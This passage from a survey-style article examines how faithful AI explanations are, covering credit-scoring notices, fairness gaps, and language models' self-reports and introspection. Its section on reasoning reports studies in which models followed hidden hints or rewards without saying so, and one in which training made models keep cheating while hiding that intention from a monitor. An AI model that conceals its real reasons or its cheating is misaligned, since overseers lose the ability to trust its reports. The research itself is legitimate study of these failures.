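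But this measure doesn't agree with Dasgupta and colleagues' measure, which is also called sufficiency. The lender refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with a short history and two of the four with high debt. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency is 0.75 for "short history" and 0.50 for "high debt", the reverse of the earlier ranking. Their measure also depends on who applies. If 90 of every 100 applicants with a short history have no other problem, the figure for "short history" drops to 0.10, although the model has not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people may need to measure faithfulness again in each new setting. For example, an explanation of a program that recognises animals might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

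Their other measure, consistency, is the probability that two cases with the same explanation get the same decision. It fits the common form less well. To find such cases, someone has to run the explanation method, and usually the model too, on many other applicants. Shanklin and colleagues' rules seem to forbid choosing comparisons this way.

Other forms of explanation also suggest that much of the incompleteness lies in the explanations rather than in the idea of faithfulness. "You would have got the loan with a longer credit history" is a definite claim that two runs of the model can confirm or refute, unlike a bare "short history" or "0.233". A lender could avoid some of these conflicts by giving its reasons in whole sentences. But when explanations are longer and in ordinary language, someone has to extract the claims before testing them. Kim and colleagues used a language model for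 this in their benchmark of game-playing programs. They point out that an explanation that mentions only a few simple behaviours may get easier tests than one that describes a broad policy.

These results favour the view that there are several kinds of transparency. An explanation can score higher or lower on each measure, but no single scale ranks the explanations, even for one model and one applicant.

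### Testing the measures themselves

A measure can be poor even when it's clear what it should measure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether measures of heatmap quality were valid, meaning that they measured what researchers intended. They couldn't check this directly because nobody knows which pixels mattered to the network, so they tested whether the measures were reliable, meaning that they gave consistent results. An unreliable measure can't be valid, though a reliable one can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos.

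They borrowed their tests from psychology. Each image acted as an examiner who ranked several heatmap methods, using the scores from a single measure. The agreement among the examiners is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. The researchers used a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. They compared four heatmap methods and an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. They measured faithfulness with AOPC, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and with a correlation based on changing one pixel at a time. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either the average colour or a random one.

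Tomsett and colleagues found that the measures could be unreliable for individual heatmaps, were sensitive to details such as the replacement colour, and did not capture the same notion of faithfulness. Their experiments used only one network and one set of photographs. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) built on this work and proposed training the networks differently to make the rankings more reliable. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several measures and report where the results differ.

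Shanklin and colleagues' theory can explain why different measures disagree, but not why a single measure's rankings vary unpredictably from image to image. Some of this variation may be genuine, because a method can do better on some images than on others. The effect of the replacement colour is harder to justify. People looking at a heatmap want to know which parts of the picture mattered, and probably have no view on whether those parts should be compared with average pixels or random ones. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such choices are part of an explanation's meaning or only part of the measuring procedure.

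Useless explanations can also pass some tests. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a heatmap marking every pixel as equally relevant satisfies several of the formal properties researchers have proposed. Yeh and colleagues define an explanation's sensitivity as the most it can change when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. Testing random attributions as well is a sensible precaution. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) did this for groups of similarly accurate models. SHAP's feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the model's actual sensitivities for California house prices, and 0.29 for wine quality, where eleven chemical features are correlated with each other. Random attributions scored about 0. So the measure detects something real, but this does not show whether 0.29 is good enough to rely on.

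#### Models with known answers

Another approach is to test explanations on a model whose workings are already known. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a fixed weight. They measured the share of an explanation's k most important features that are also among the k features with the largest weights. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) likewise tests explanation methods on models that are sums of separate parts. It warns that removal tests guarantee only certain desirable properties related to faithfulness, not an exact match between the explanation and the model.

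Additive models are the easy case. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree on them, and most attribution methods can recover a linear model correctly, so success on them is weak evidence about models with interactions. Tomsett and colleagues tried to plant known answers in images they generated by fixed rules, but could do so only for very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to more complex ones.

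Evaluators who build a model with a known rule can detect when an explanation names a feature the model never uses. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide an effect that two features produce together. In the credit model, for example, even the full rule doesn't specify how much of such an effect is due to debt.

#### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting half the words of a film review leaves text that is no longer normal English. A language model's score may then fall because the deleted words mattered, or because its training data contained no such broken text. Comprehensiveness counts both as evidence for the explanation. The credit model does not have this problem, because people of all eight kinds could apply.

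One remedy is to use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which keep every word but blank out some of the numbers that represent it inside the model. The share blanked out depends on how much importance the explanation gives the word. This avoids gaps in the text, but the test then destroys more information when an explanation gives high importance to many words than when it does so for only a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore adjusts for the amount of information each method is expected to lose.

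Removing scattered pixels from an image takes away little information, because the neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing, so Yeh and colleagues also tried removing whole squares. Another method, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the supposedly important pixels from all the training images and trains a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate, the pixels probably mattered. Retraining means that the altered images no longer differ from the training data, but the test is on a different network from the one that made the decision. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, and it can only evaluate an explanation method as a whole, so an applicant can't use it to check whether their own explanation is faithful.

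### Explanations for men and for women

An explanation method can be reasonably faithful on average but less faithful for some groups. Dai and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic program that wrongly relies on facts such as the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but misleadingly point to symptoms for female patients, doctors will learn to distrust the program only when they treat men. Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on three datasets and found that gaps between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

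In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in language models. They applied six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five models and rated the explanations on seven measures. Four were versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measured how simple an explanation is, and one measured how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Some tests used pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his", and the models had to identify the gender. In other tests they had to recognise stereotypes or predict reoffending from short descriptions of people's criminal records.

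Out of 5,040 combinations of model, method, measure, dataset and training run, 3,647 (72.4%) showed a statistically significant difference between the genders. In 2,761 (54.8%), the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average explanation in the better group scores higher than about 58% of those in the other group.

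Which gender had the higher faithfulness scores seemed to depend more on the model than on the explanation method, so these figures do not mean that women consistently get worse explanations. Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch only on the paired sentences, which treat the genders symmetrically. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant gap, so biased training data is not the whole cause.

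The paired sentences are an odd test, however, because the model's task is to predict gender. A model that learned to tell any two words apart might show a similar gap, so this result may have little to do with gender in particular. The tests on reoffending are closer to a real decision, but their findings depend heavily on the measure. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency showed a significant gap in 63% of runs, while the soft versions did so in fewer than 40%. For the stereotypes, the figures were 71.5% and less than 20%. Some of the apparent inequality may therefore come from how the models react to deleted words.

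Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may have smaller gaps, but the evidence for this is thin. Their largest model had about 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It also seems to have given everyone in the reoffending data the same answer, since its accuracy was 0 for one class and 1 for the other.

Later work has examined the fairness of explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) compared the justifications that language models write for their decisions about people from different demographic groups. All eight measures showed significant differences, and one model's gap in justification length was 5.9 times as large as another's. Most of these measures concern style, such as length, tone and hedging, and the one closest to faithfulness is only a rough proxy for it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence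 (AI)* (2026) describes a "double jeopardy" in medicine, in which the groups most at risk from discriminatory predictions also get the least reliable explanations.

A gap between groups can also arise when neither the model nor the explanation method treats the groups differently. Suppose the lender always gives "high debt" as its reason for a refusal. For applicants with high debt and a short history but no late payments, removing the debt lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. For applicants who also have late payments, it is 0. If most of the refused men are in the first situation and most of the refused women in the second, the men's explanations will look far more faithful, although the model contains nothing about gender. An auditor can check for this by comparing men and women with the same debts, payment records and credit histories. If the gap disappears,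 the mix of cases caused it. The women would still get less informative explanations, which the lender could improve by telling applicants with both high debt and late payments that clearing only one will not lower their score.

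## The reasons given for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant has to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect. The lender must report its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the main reasons or tells the applicant that they have a right to ask for them.

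Regulation B sets conditions that every notice must meet, without using a numerical threshold. A notice therefore either complies or does not, even though a person can know the grounds of a decision more or less well.

### What the notice must contain

The reasons must be specific, and they must be the "principal" ones. A lender cannot simply report that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, for example by writing "you scored 0.80". *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also bars the lender from leaving out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

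These conditions require much less than complete knowledge of the grounds. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The main difficulty is deciding which reasons are "principal" and should be reported, since a scoring system may have dozens of factors that each move the score a little.

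The same duty applies when a person makes the decision. If a loan officer judges the application, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. Some lenders score an application first and then pass it to an officer. Their reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was inconclusive and the officer then refused credit.

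For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar. The two comparisons suit a system that adds up points for each factor, as SCHUFA's does, but not the credit model, where the 0.40 and the last 0.20 depend on combinations of features, so no feature has a score of its own.

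### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It later issued a second circular about the proper use of its sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of unrelated documents. It gave general reasons in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and made compliance easier, was cutting back its enforcement, and saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. The withdrawal does not change what the Act or Regulation B requires, and the CFPB added that it was "not necessarily final".

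In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because it put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which criticises the change, traces the test to 1977. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the government's audit office.

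Shanklin and colleagues found that the 2026 rule left in place the duty to notify applicants, and the CFPB's official page on Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices among the regulation's topics. So a recent immigrant can still learn that a short credit history counted against them. But they can no longer argue under Regulation B that penalizing short histories is unlawful merely because it affects people of their national origin more than others.

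### A bank's method for choosing reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose the reasons when a model is too complicated for a simple comparison of points. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the method. It has four steps:

1. Choose an approved applicant, real or invented, as the reference profile.
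2. Group closely related features into factors.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the refused applicant.
4. Report the factors with the largest values.

Step 3 uses log-odds instead of probabilities, because engineers usually fit credit models on that scale. If p is the estimated probability of default, the log-odds are

f = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

The Shapley values then add up to the difference in f between the refused applicant and the reference profile. Nair and colleagues call this version, which uses a single reference profile, "baseline Shapley".

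They tried the method on a neural network trained on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features. The imaginary lender refused anyone whose risk of default was above 25%. The reference profile had a risk of 1.6%, and one of the refused applicants had a risk of 85.8%. These were the largest contributions to the difference:

| Without grouping | Share | With grouping | Share |
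| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts 30 days late | 31% | Late payments | 76% |
| Amount past due | 29% | Age of credit history | 30% |
| Age of credit history | 27% | | |
| Accounts 60 days late | 17% | | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because other features counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Without grouping, a notice with two reasons would mention late payments twice and leave out the age of the credit history. Grouping also avoids running the model on people who could hardly exist, such as someone with accounts 60 days late but none 30 days late.

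However, a group can be too vague for a notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats an applicant's card balance, credit limit and share of the limit in use as one group. If this group ranks first, the lender still doesn't know whether to tell the applicant that the balance is too high or the limit too low.

### Which choices the law supports

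Shanklin and colleagues examined how far the law and the purposes of the notice justify this method. Congress wanted notices to deter discrimination, reasoning that lenders who must explain their refusals are less likely to base them on race or sex. Notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances. Both purposes require reasons that are true of the model. Otherwise a lender could hide an unlawful reason behind a lawful one, and applicants would work on the wrong problem.

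The law gives the most guidance on the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, one of the CFPB's methods compares applicants with people who only just passed, and an applicant who wants to improve needs to know where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be an approved profile close to the borderline. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, but their example used a much safer profile, with a risk of 1.6% against a limit of 25%.

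A lender that compares refused applicants with borderline ones still has a good deal of choice about which borderline applicants to use. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit applicants and compared each refused one with 50 approved applicants just below the risk limit, picked either at random or for their similarity to the refused person. Switching between these methods changed the top reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of borderline applicants mattered more than the model's errors.

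One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had an account at least 90 days late and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments were by far the largest reason for refusal, and card debt counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group had also been late with payments, and card debt became the largest reason in that comparison. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large.

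The same case shows a risk in naming a factor without saying how it counted. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file was the second-largest reason in the comparison with the random group. This was because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately wrote a formula in which young files lower the risk of people who use a lot of their credit. Real lending may not work like this, but a notice that gave "age of credit file" as a reason would seem to meet the CFPB's conditions, and nearly everyone would think it meant the file was too young.

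Shanklin and colleagues found no settled way for a notice to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the combination, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the combination would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

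The split has the advantage of not counting the same 4 twice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the running example, where it would leave out both the debt and the late payments. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley values needs a further argument that they serve the notice's purposes. This favours the view that there are several kinds of transparency. Dividing responsibility for a score and telling someone what to fix can require different notices, both true, and Regulation B does not rank one above the other.

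### When the notice has room for one reason

Suppose the lender in the running example wants to give the applicant with high debt, late payments and a short credit history a single reason. If we treat the scores as probabilities of default, Nair and colleagues' method gives these values in log-odds:

| Reference profile | High debt | Late payments | Short history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No problems (0.10) | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
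| No problems, with debt and late payments as one factor | 2.48 together | | 1.10 |
| Same debt and late payments, longer history (0.50) | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

In the first row, three reasons tie, so a notice that gives only one would omit two equally important ones. If the lender groups debt and late payments together, they become the main reason. With a borderline reference, the short history is the only reason.

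Shanklin and colleagues' argument supports the last row. "Length of credit history" is a good answer for this applicant because a longer history is the only single change that would have got them the loan. If a clerk had ticked that box by mistake, the notice would also prompt the applicant to check it.

The length of the history is a worse answer for an applicant with high debt and a short history but no late payments. The closest approved profile again has the same debt and a longer history, so the notice would again give the history as the reason. The lender would give this reason to everyone it refuses. But this second applicant could also get the loan by paying off the debt, which would lower the score to 0.20, and the notice would not mention that option. A lender that wants to help people improve should add the debt as a second reason. For the first applicant, it should add that clearing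 only the debt or only the late payments will not help, which is more than the CFPB requires.

### Tests of commercial explanation tools

Several companies sell software that picks out the reasons for refusing credit. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues worked with FinRegLab, an American non-profit that tests financial technology, to test tools from seven of these companies, along with free methods such as LIME and SHAP. The companies had to explain the same credit models, which the researchers had trained on American credit records from 2009 to 2017 with up to 652 features. Four of the companies also supplied a total of six models of their own.

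The researchers assessed whether each tool reliably found features related to the model's decisions (fidelity), whether different tools found the same features (consistency), and whether the results helped someone with a task, such as improving an applicant's chances of approval (usability). FinRegLab (2022) reported that some tools found the factors that drove the models' behaviour, but no tool was best at every task. It also warned users to interpret the results carefully because many of the features were correlated. Lenders can't use the study to choose a product because the researchers hid which company had produced which results.

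The study also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a lender loses by using a simpler model. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Small neural network, 44 features | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, 44 features | 0.820 |
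| Six company models | 0.844 to 0.871 |
| Large neural network, all features | 0.860 |
| Boosted decision trees, all features | 0.871 |

One of the six company models used only 20 features and a design intended to make it easier to interpret. Its AUC must have been at least 0.844, since none of the six scored lower. That is within 0.027 of the best model in the study, which lends some support to Rudin's advice to start with a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. The support is limited because the company kept the design secret, so outsiders cannot judge how readable the model is.

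### The European rules

European law puts more weight on whether the applicant can understand the explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit too weak. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

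The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. Telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

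Under the ruling, the lender in the running example could tell the applicant that a longer credit history would have led to an approval, but that clearing only the debt or only the late payments would not. This is more useful than "length of credit history", which would be enough in the United States. But the European right covers only automated decisions and applies only if the person asks, while an American lender must notify everyone it refuses, including those refused by a loan officer.

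Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal would keep the date for Article 86 but postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk. A delay on those terms would leave it unclear whether a refused applicant could use Article 86 in the meantime.

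## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

A lender can't ask the credit model why it refused someone, but could give the same application to a language model, which would recommend a decision and write a paragraph explaining it. This paragraph is a self-report, which is what a person or a language model says about the grounds of its own decision. It would probably read better than a list of Shapley values. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of sensible reasons for refusing loans, so the paragraph could easily be plausible without being faithful.

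### Changing the input and checking the explanation

Researchers can test a self-report by changing the input, as they do with feature attributions. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test in which researchers insert a word into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the word mattered, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. The test measures how often the explanation leaves the word out.

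*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identified two flaws in this test. A model can get a perfect result by repeating its entire input as the explanation, because the explanation then omits nothing. The test also ignores how much the probabilities change. It counts a word that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, because the most likely answer changes, but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

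Siegel and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a correlation. They first measure the effect of each inserted word:

effect = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the model gives to answer y before and after the insertion, and the sum covers all possible answers. If there are only two answers, the move from 49% to 51% is an effect of 0.02, and the move from 1% to 49% is an effect of 0.48. They then check whether explanations mention the words with large effects more often than the words with small ones:

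faithfulness = [ (average effect of mentioned words − average effect of unmentioned words) / s ] × √( p × (1 − p) )

Here, s is the standard deviation of the effects, and p is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. The result is an ordinary correlation.

We can compare the two tests on the credit model by adding one problem to an applicant's file and using the change in the score as the effect. Suppose there are three explainers. A mentions the added problem only if it turned an approval into a refusal. B cites late payments whenever there are any, and nothing else. C copies out the whole file.

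| Already in the file | Added | Score | Effect | A mentions it | B mentions it | C mentions it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High debt, short history | Late payments | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Short history | Late payments | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |
| High debt | Short history | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.30 | yes | no | yes |
| Nothing | Short history | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | no | no | yes |

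Two of the additions change the decision. A and C mention both, so they get perfect scores on the yes-or-no test, while B misses one. The correlation is 0.87 for A and 0.22 for B. It is undefined for C, because C mentions every addition, leaving none unmentioned for comparison.

Siegel and colleagues tried both tests on Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. These are the results for the largest one when it answered first and explained afterwards:

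| Task | Decisive words left out | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations of the multiple-choice answers look the most faithful on the first measure and the least faithful on the second. These explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, much like C. Having the model write its explanation before its answer lowered the correlation on the first two tasks and raised it on the third, so it did not reliably help.

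The correlation also has limitations. In one case, the model had to judge whether a sentence about a carriage pulled by four horses contradicted the claim that the horses were scrawny. When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the model switched towards "contradiction" and explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The test counts this explanation as faithful because it contains "joyous", without checking whether the reasoning makes sense. The test also misses explanations that use a synonym of the inserted word. More recent measures have not settled how to judge faithfulness, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that different measures can disagree substantially about the explanations that language models write.

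### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may be a better source than an explanation given afterward if the model uses it, but Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount early evidence that models often do not. In 2023, researchers cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and the model often gave the same answer. Between 2023 and early 2025, other researchers added a biased hint to the question, and models followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

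Those models are now several generations old, but a 2026 model can behave in a similar way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added background instructions containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This behaviour depended on small details of the wording and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model. The experiment shows that such an omission is still possible, but it does not measure how common it is.

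Training can make omissions more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised models during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the models kept cheating but hid the intention. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. A lender could easily cause the same problem by training a model never to write about applicants' postcodes. The files would then contain no trace of postcodes, whether or not the decisions still depended on them.

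### Can a model report how much each factor counts?

A model's explanation can mention a factor without stating how much that factor affected the decision. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can report this. This is difficult to test because a model could guess the right answer. For example, most people prefer large flats to small ones, so a model that reports valuing floor space may be repeating common sense.

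They got around this by giving the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. He then chose whichever flat had the higher value of

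w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where each w is a weight and each a is the flat's value on that attribute, converted to a common scale. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training examples contained only the choices, never the weights.

The experiment then had three steps:

1. The models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These are the weights the models actually used.
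2. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not work out the weights from them.
3. The researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half.

They also asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, to report weights. Finally, they tested 100 new characters for whom they had not instilled any preferences, so that the models chose by whatever they already associated with, say, Jean Valjean and breakfast cereal. The table gives the correlations:

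| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights used and weights instilled | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

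The near-zero results for the original models are the most important control because they rule out common sense as the explanation for the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Those correlations are still modest. GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights it used (0.54 squared is 0.29), and about 55% after training on correct reports. The trained models came close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, a correlation of about 0.80.

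The improvement for the new characters suggests that the training taught the models something general about reporting. But these results are harder to interpret because the new weights were not random, so a model could also score higher by getting better at guessing what Jean Valjean would like.

The experiment covers only decisions that a weighted sum describes well. A weighted sum does not describe the lender's credit rule well, so even an accurate list of three weights would leave the applicant unsure whether paying off only the debt would help. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training extends to other kinds of internal process.

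### Two conditions for introspection

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes, so they could have reported the weights correctly without examining how they were choosing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that a report must meet to count as introspection in a strong sense.

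One requirement for introspection is privileged access, which means having information about one's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. A report that anyone could predict from the question alone is no evidence that the model consulted its internal states. The other requirement is second-order computation, in which part of the model represents the model's own processing instead of merely reacting to it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) get too large. The rule might be right nearly every time, but it would not be monitoring the network's states as such.

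Singh and colleagues used the first condition to re-examine a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, a model read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her. The researchers sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Doing so seemed to require access to its activations. But a simple classifier did as well as the model or better when Singh and colleagues gave it only the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them. They also trained the sorting method on randomly shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

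Their other main target was a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected "thought". The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected only about 20% of the injections but rarely raised false alarms. Nobody could detect the injection from the question, so this experiment does involve privileged access. However, a model could also succeed just by detecting that something was unusual.

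To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Two of the models that had passed Lindsey's version, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, the models could not reliably distinguish the first two. This is good evidence that the original test was too easy, but it does not show that models are incapable of introspection, nor do Singh and colleagues claim so. They also acknowledge having no direct test for second-order computation, so even a model that passed their harder version might not meet the second condition.

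Plunkett and colleagues' result holds up fairly well against this criticism. Singh and colleagues call it the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They accept that the random weights, the comparison with the original models and the separate conversations control well for privileged access. They leave open whether the models met the second condition, because the models may have retrieved stored facts about their preferences instead of monitoring a decision.

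They add that the access is privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation. Anyone who can make the model choose many times can estimate the weights from its choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did. So asking the model is mainly useful to people who cannot run such experiments, such as applicants.

Whether an accurate report comes from introspection or from a stored fact hardly matters for most applicants, but it does in two situations. First, if the lender retrains the model, the decisions might change while the stored fact stays the same. Second, a stored fact describes how the model usually decides, so it would not reveal that something odd had happened in one person's case. In Creel's terms, a stored fact could provide functional transparency but not run transparency. The correlations in the table show that models can report the grounds of their decisions with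 different degrees of accuracy, but this difference between the usual rule and a particular run again favours the view that there are several kinds of transparency.

### Models trained to explain themselves and each other

Another way to test for privileged access is to check whether a model explains itself better than other models can explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to describe what certain patterns in Llama's activations represented, predict what would happen if someone altered its activations, and predict whether its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the question. The last task is similar to telling a refused loan applicant whether the lender would have approved them without the late payments.

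A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B was generally better at explaining the original than other models were, including more capable ones. In the first task, the models described single patterns, and another language model scored how well their descriptions matched the accepted ones, from 0 to 100. The copy scored 76.2, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best, and Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model of similar size, scored 70.3. The gap was wider when the models described whole activations. On a different measure used for that task, the copy scored 49.7, the larger Llama 33.8 and Qwen 21.1.

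But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the copy, scoring 77.0 and 49.3. The advantage seems to come from similarity to the target, and a copy is the most similar model possible. Singh and colleagues explain results like these by noting that a copy already represents information in the same internal format as the original, while a different model has to learn to translate it. This makes a copy convenient for explaining a model, but does not show that the model introspects.

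### Putting internal states into words

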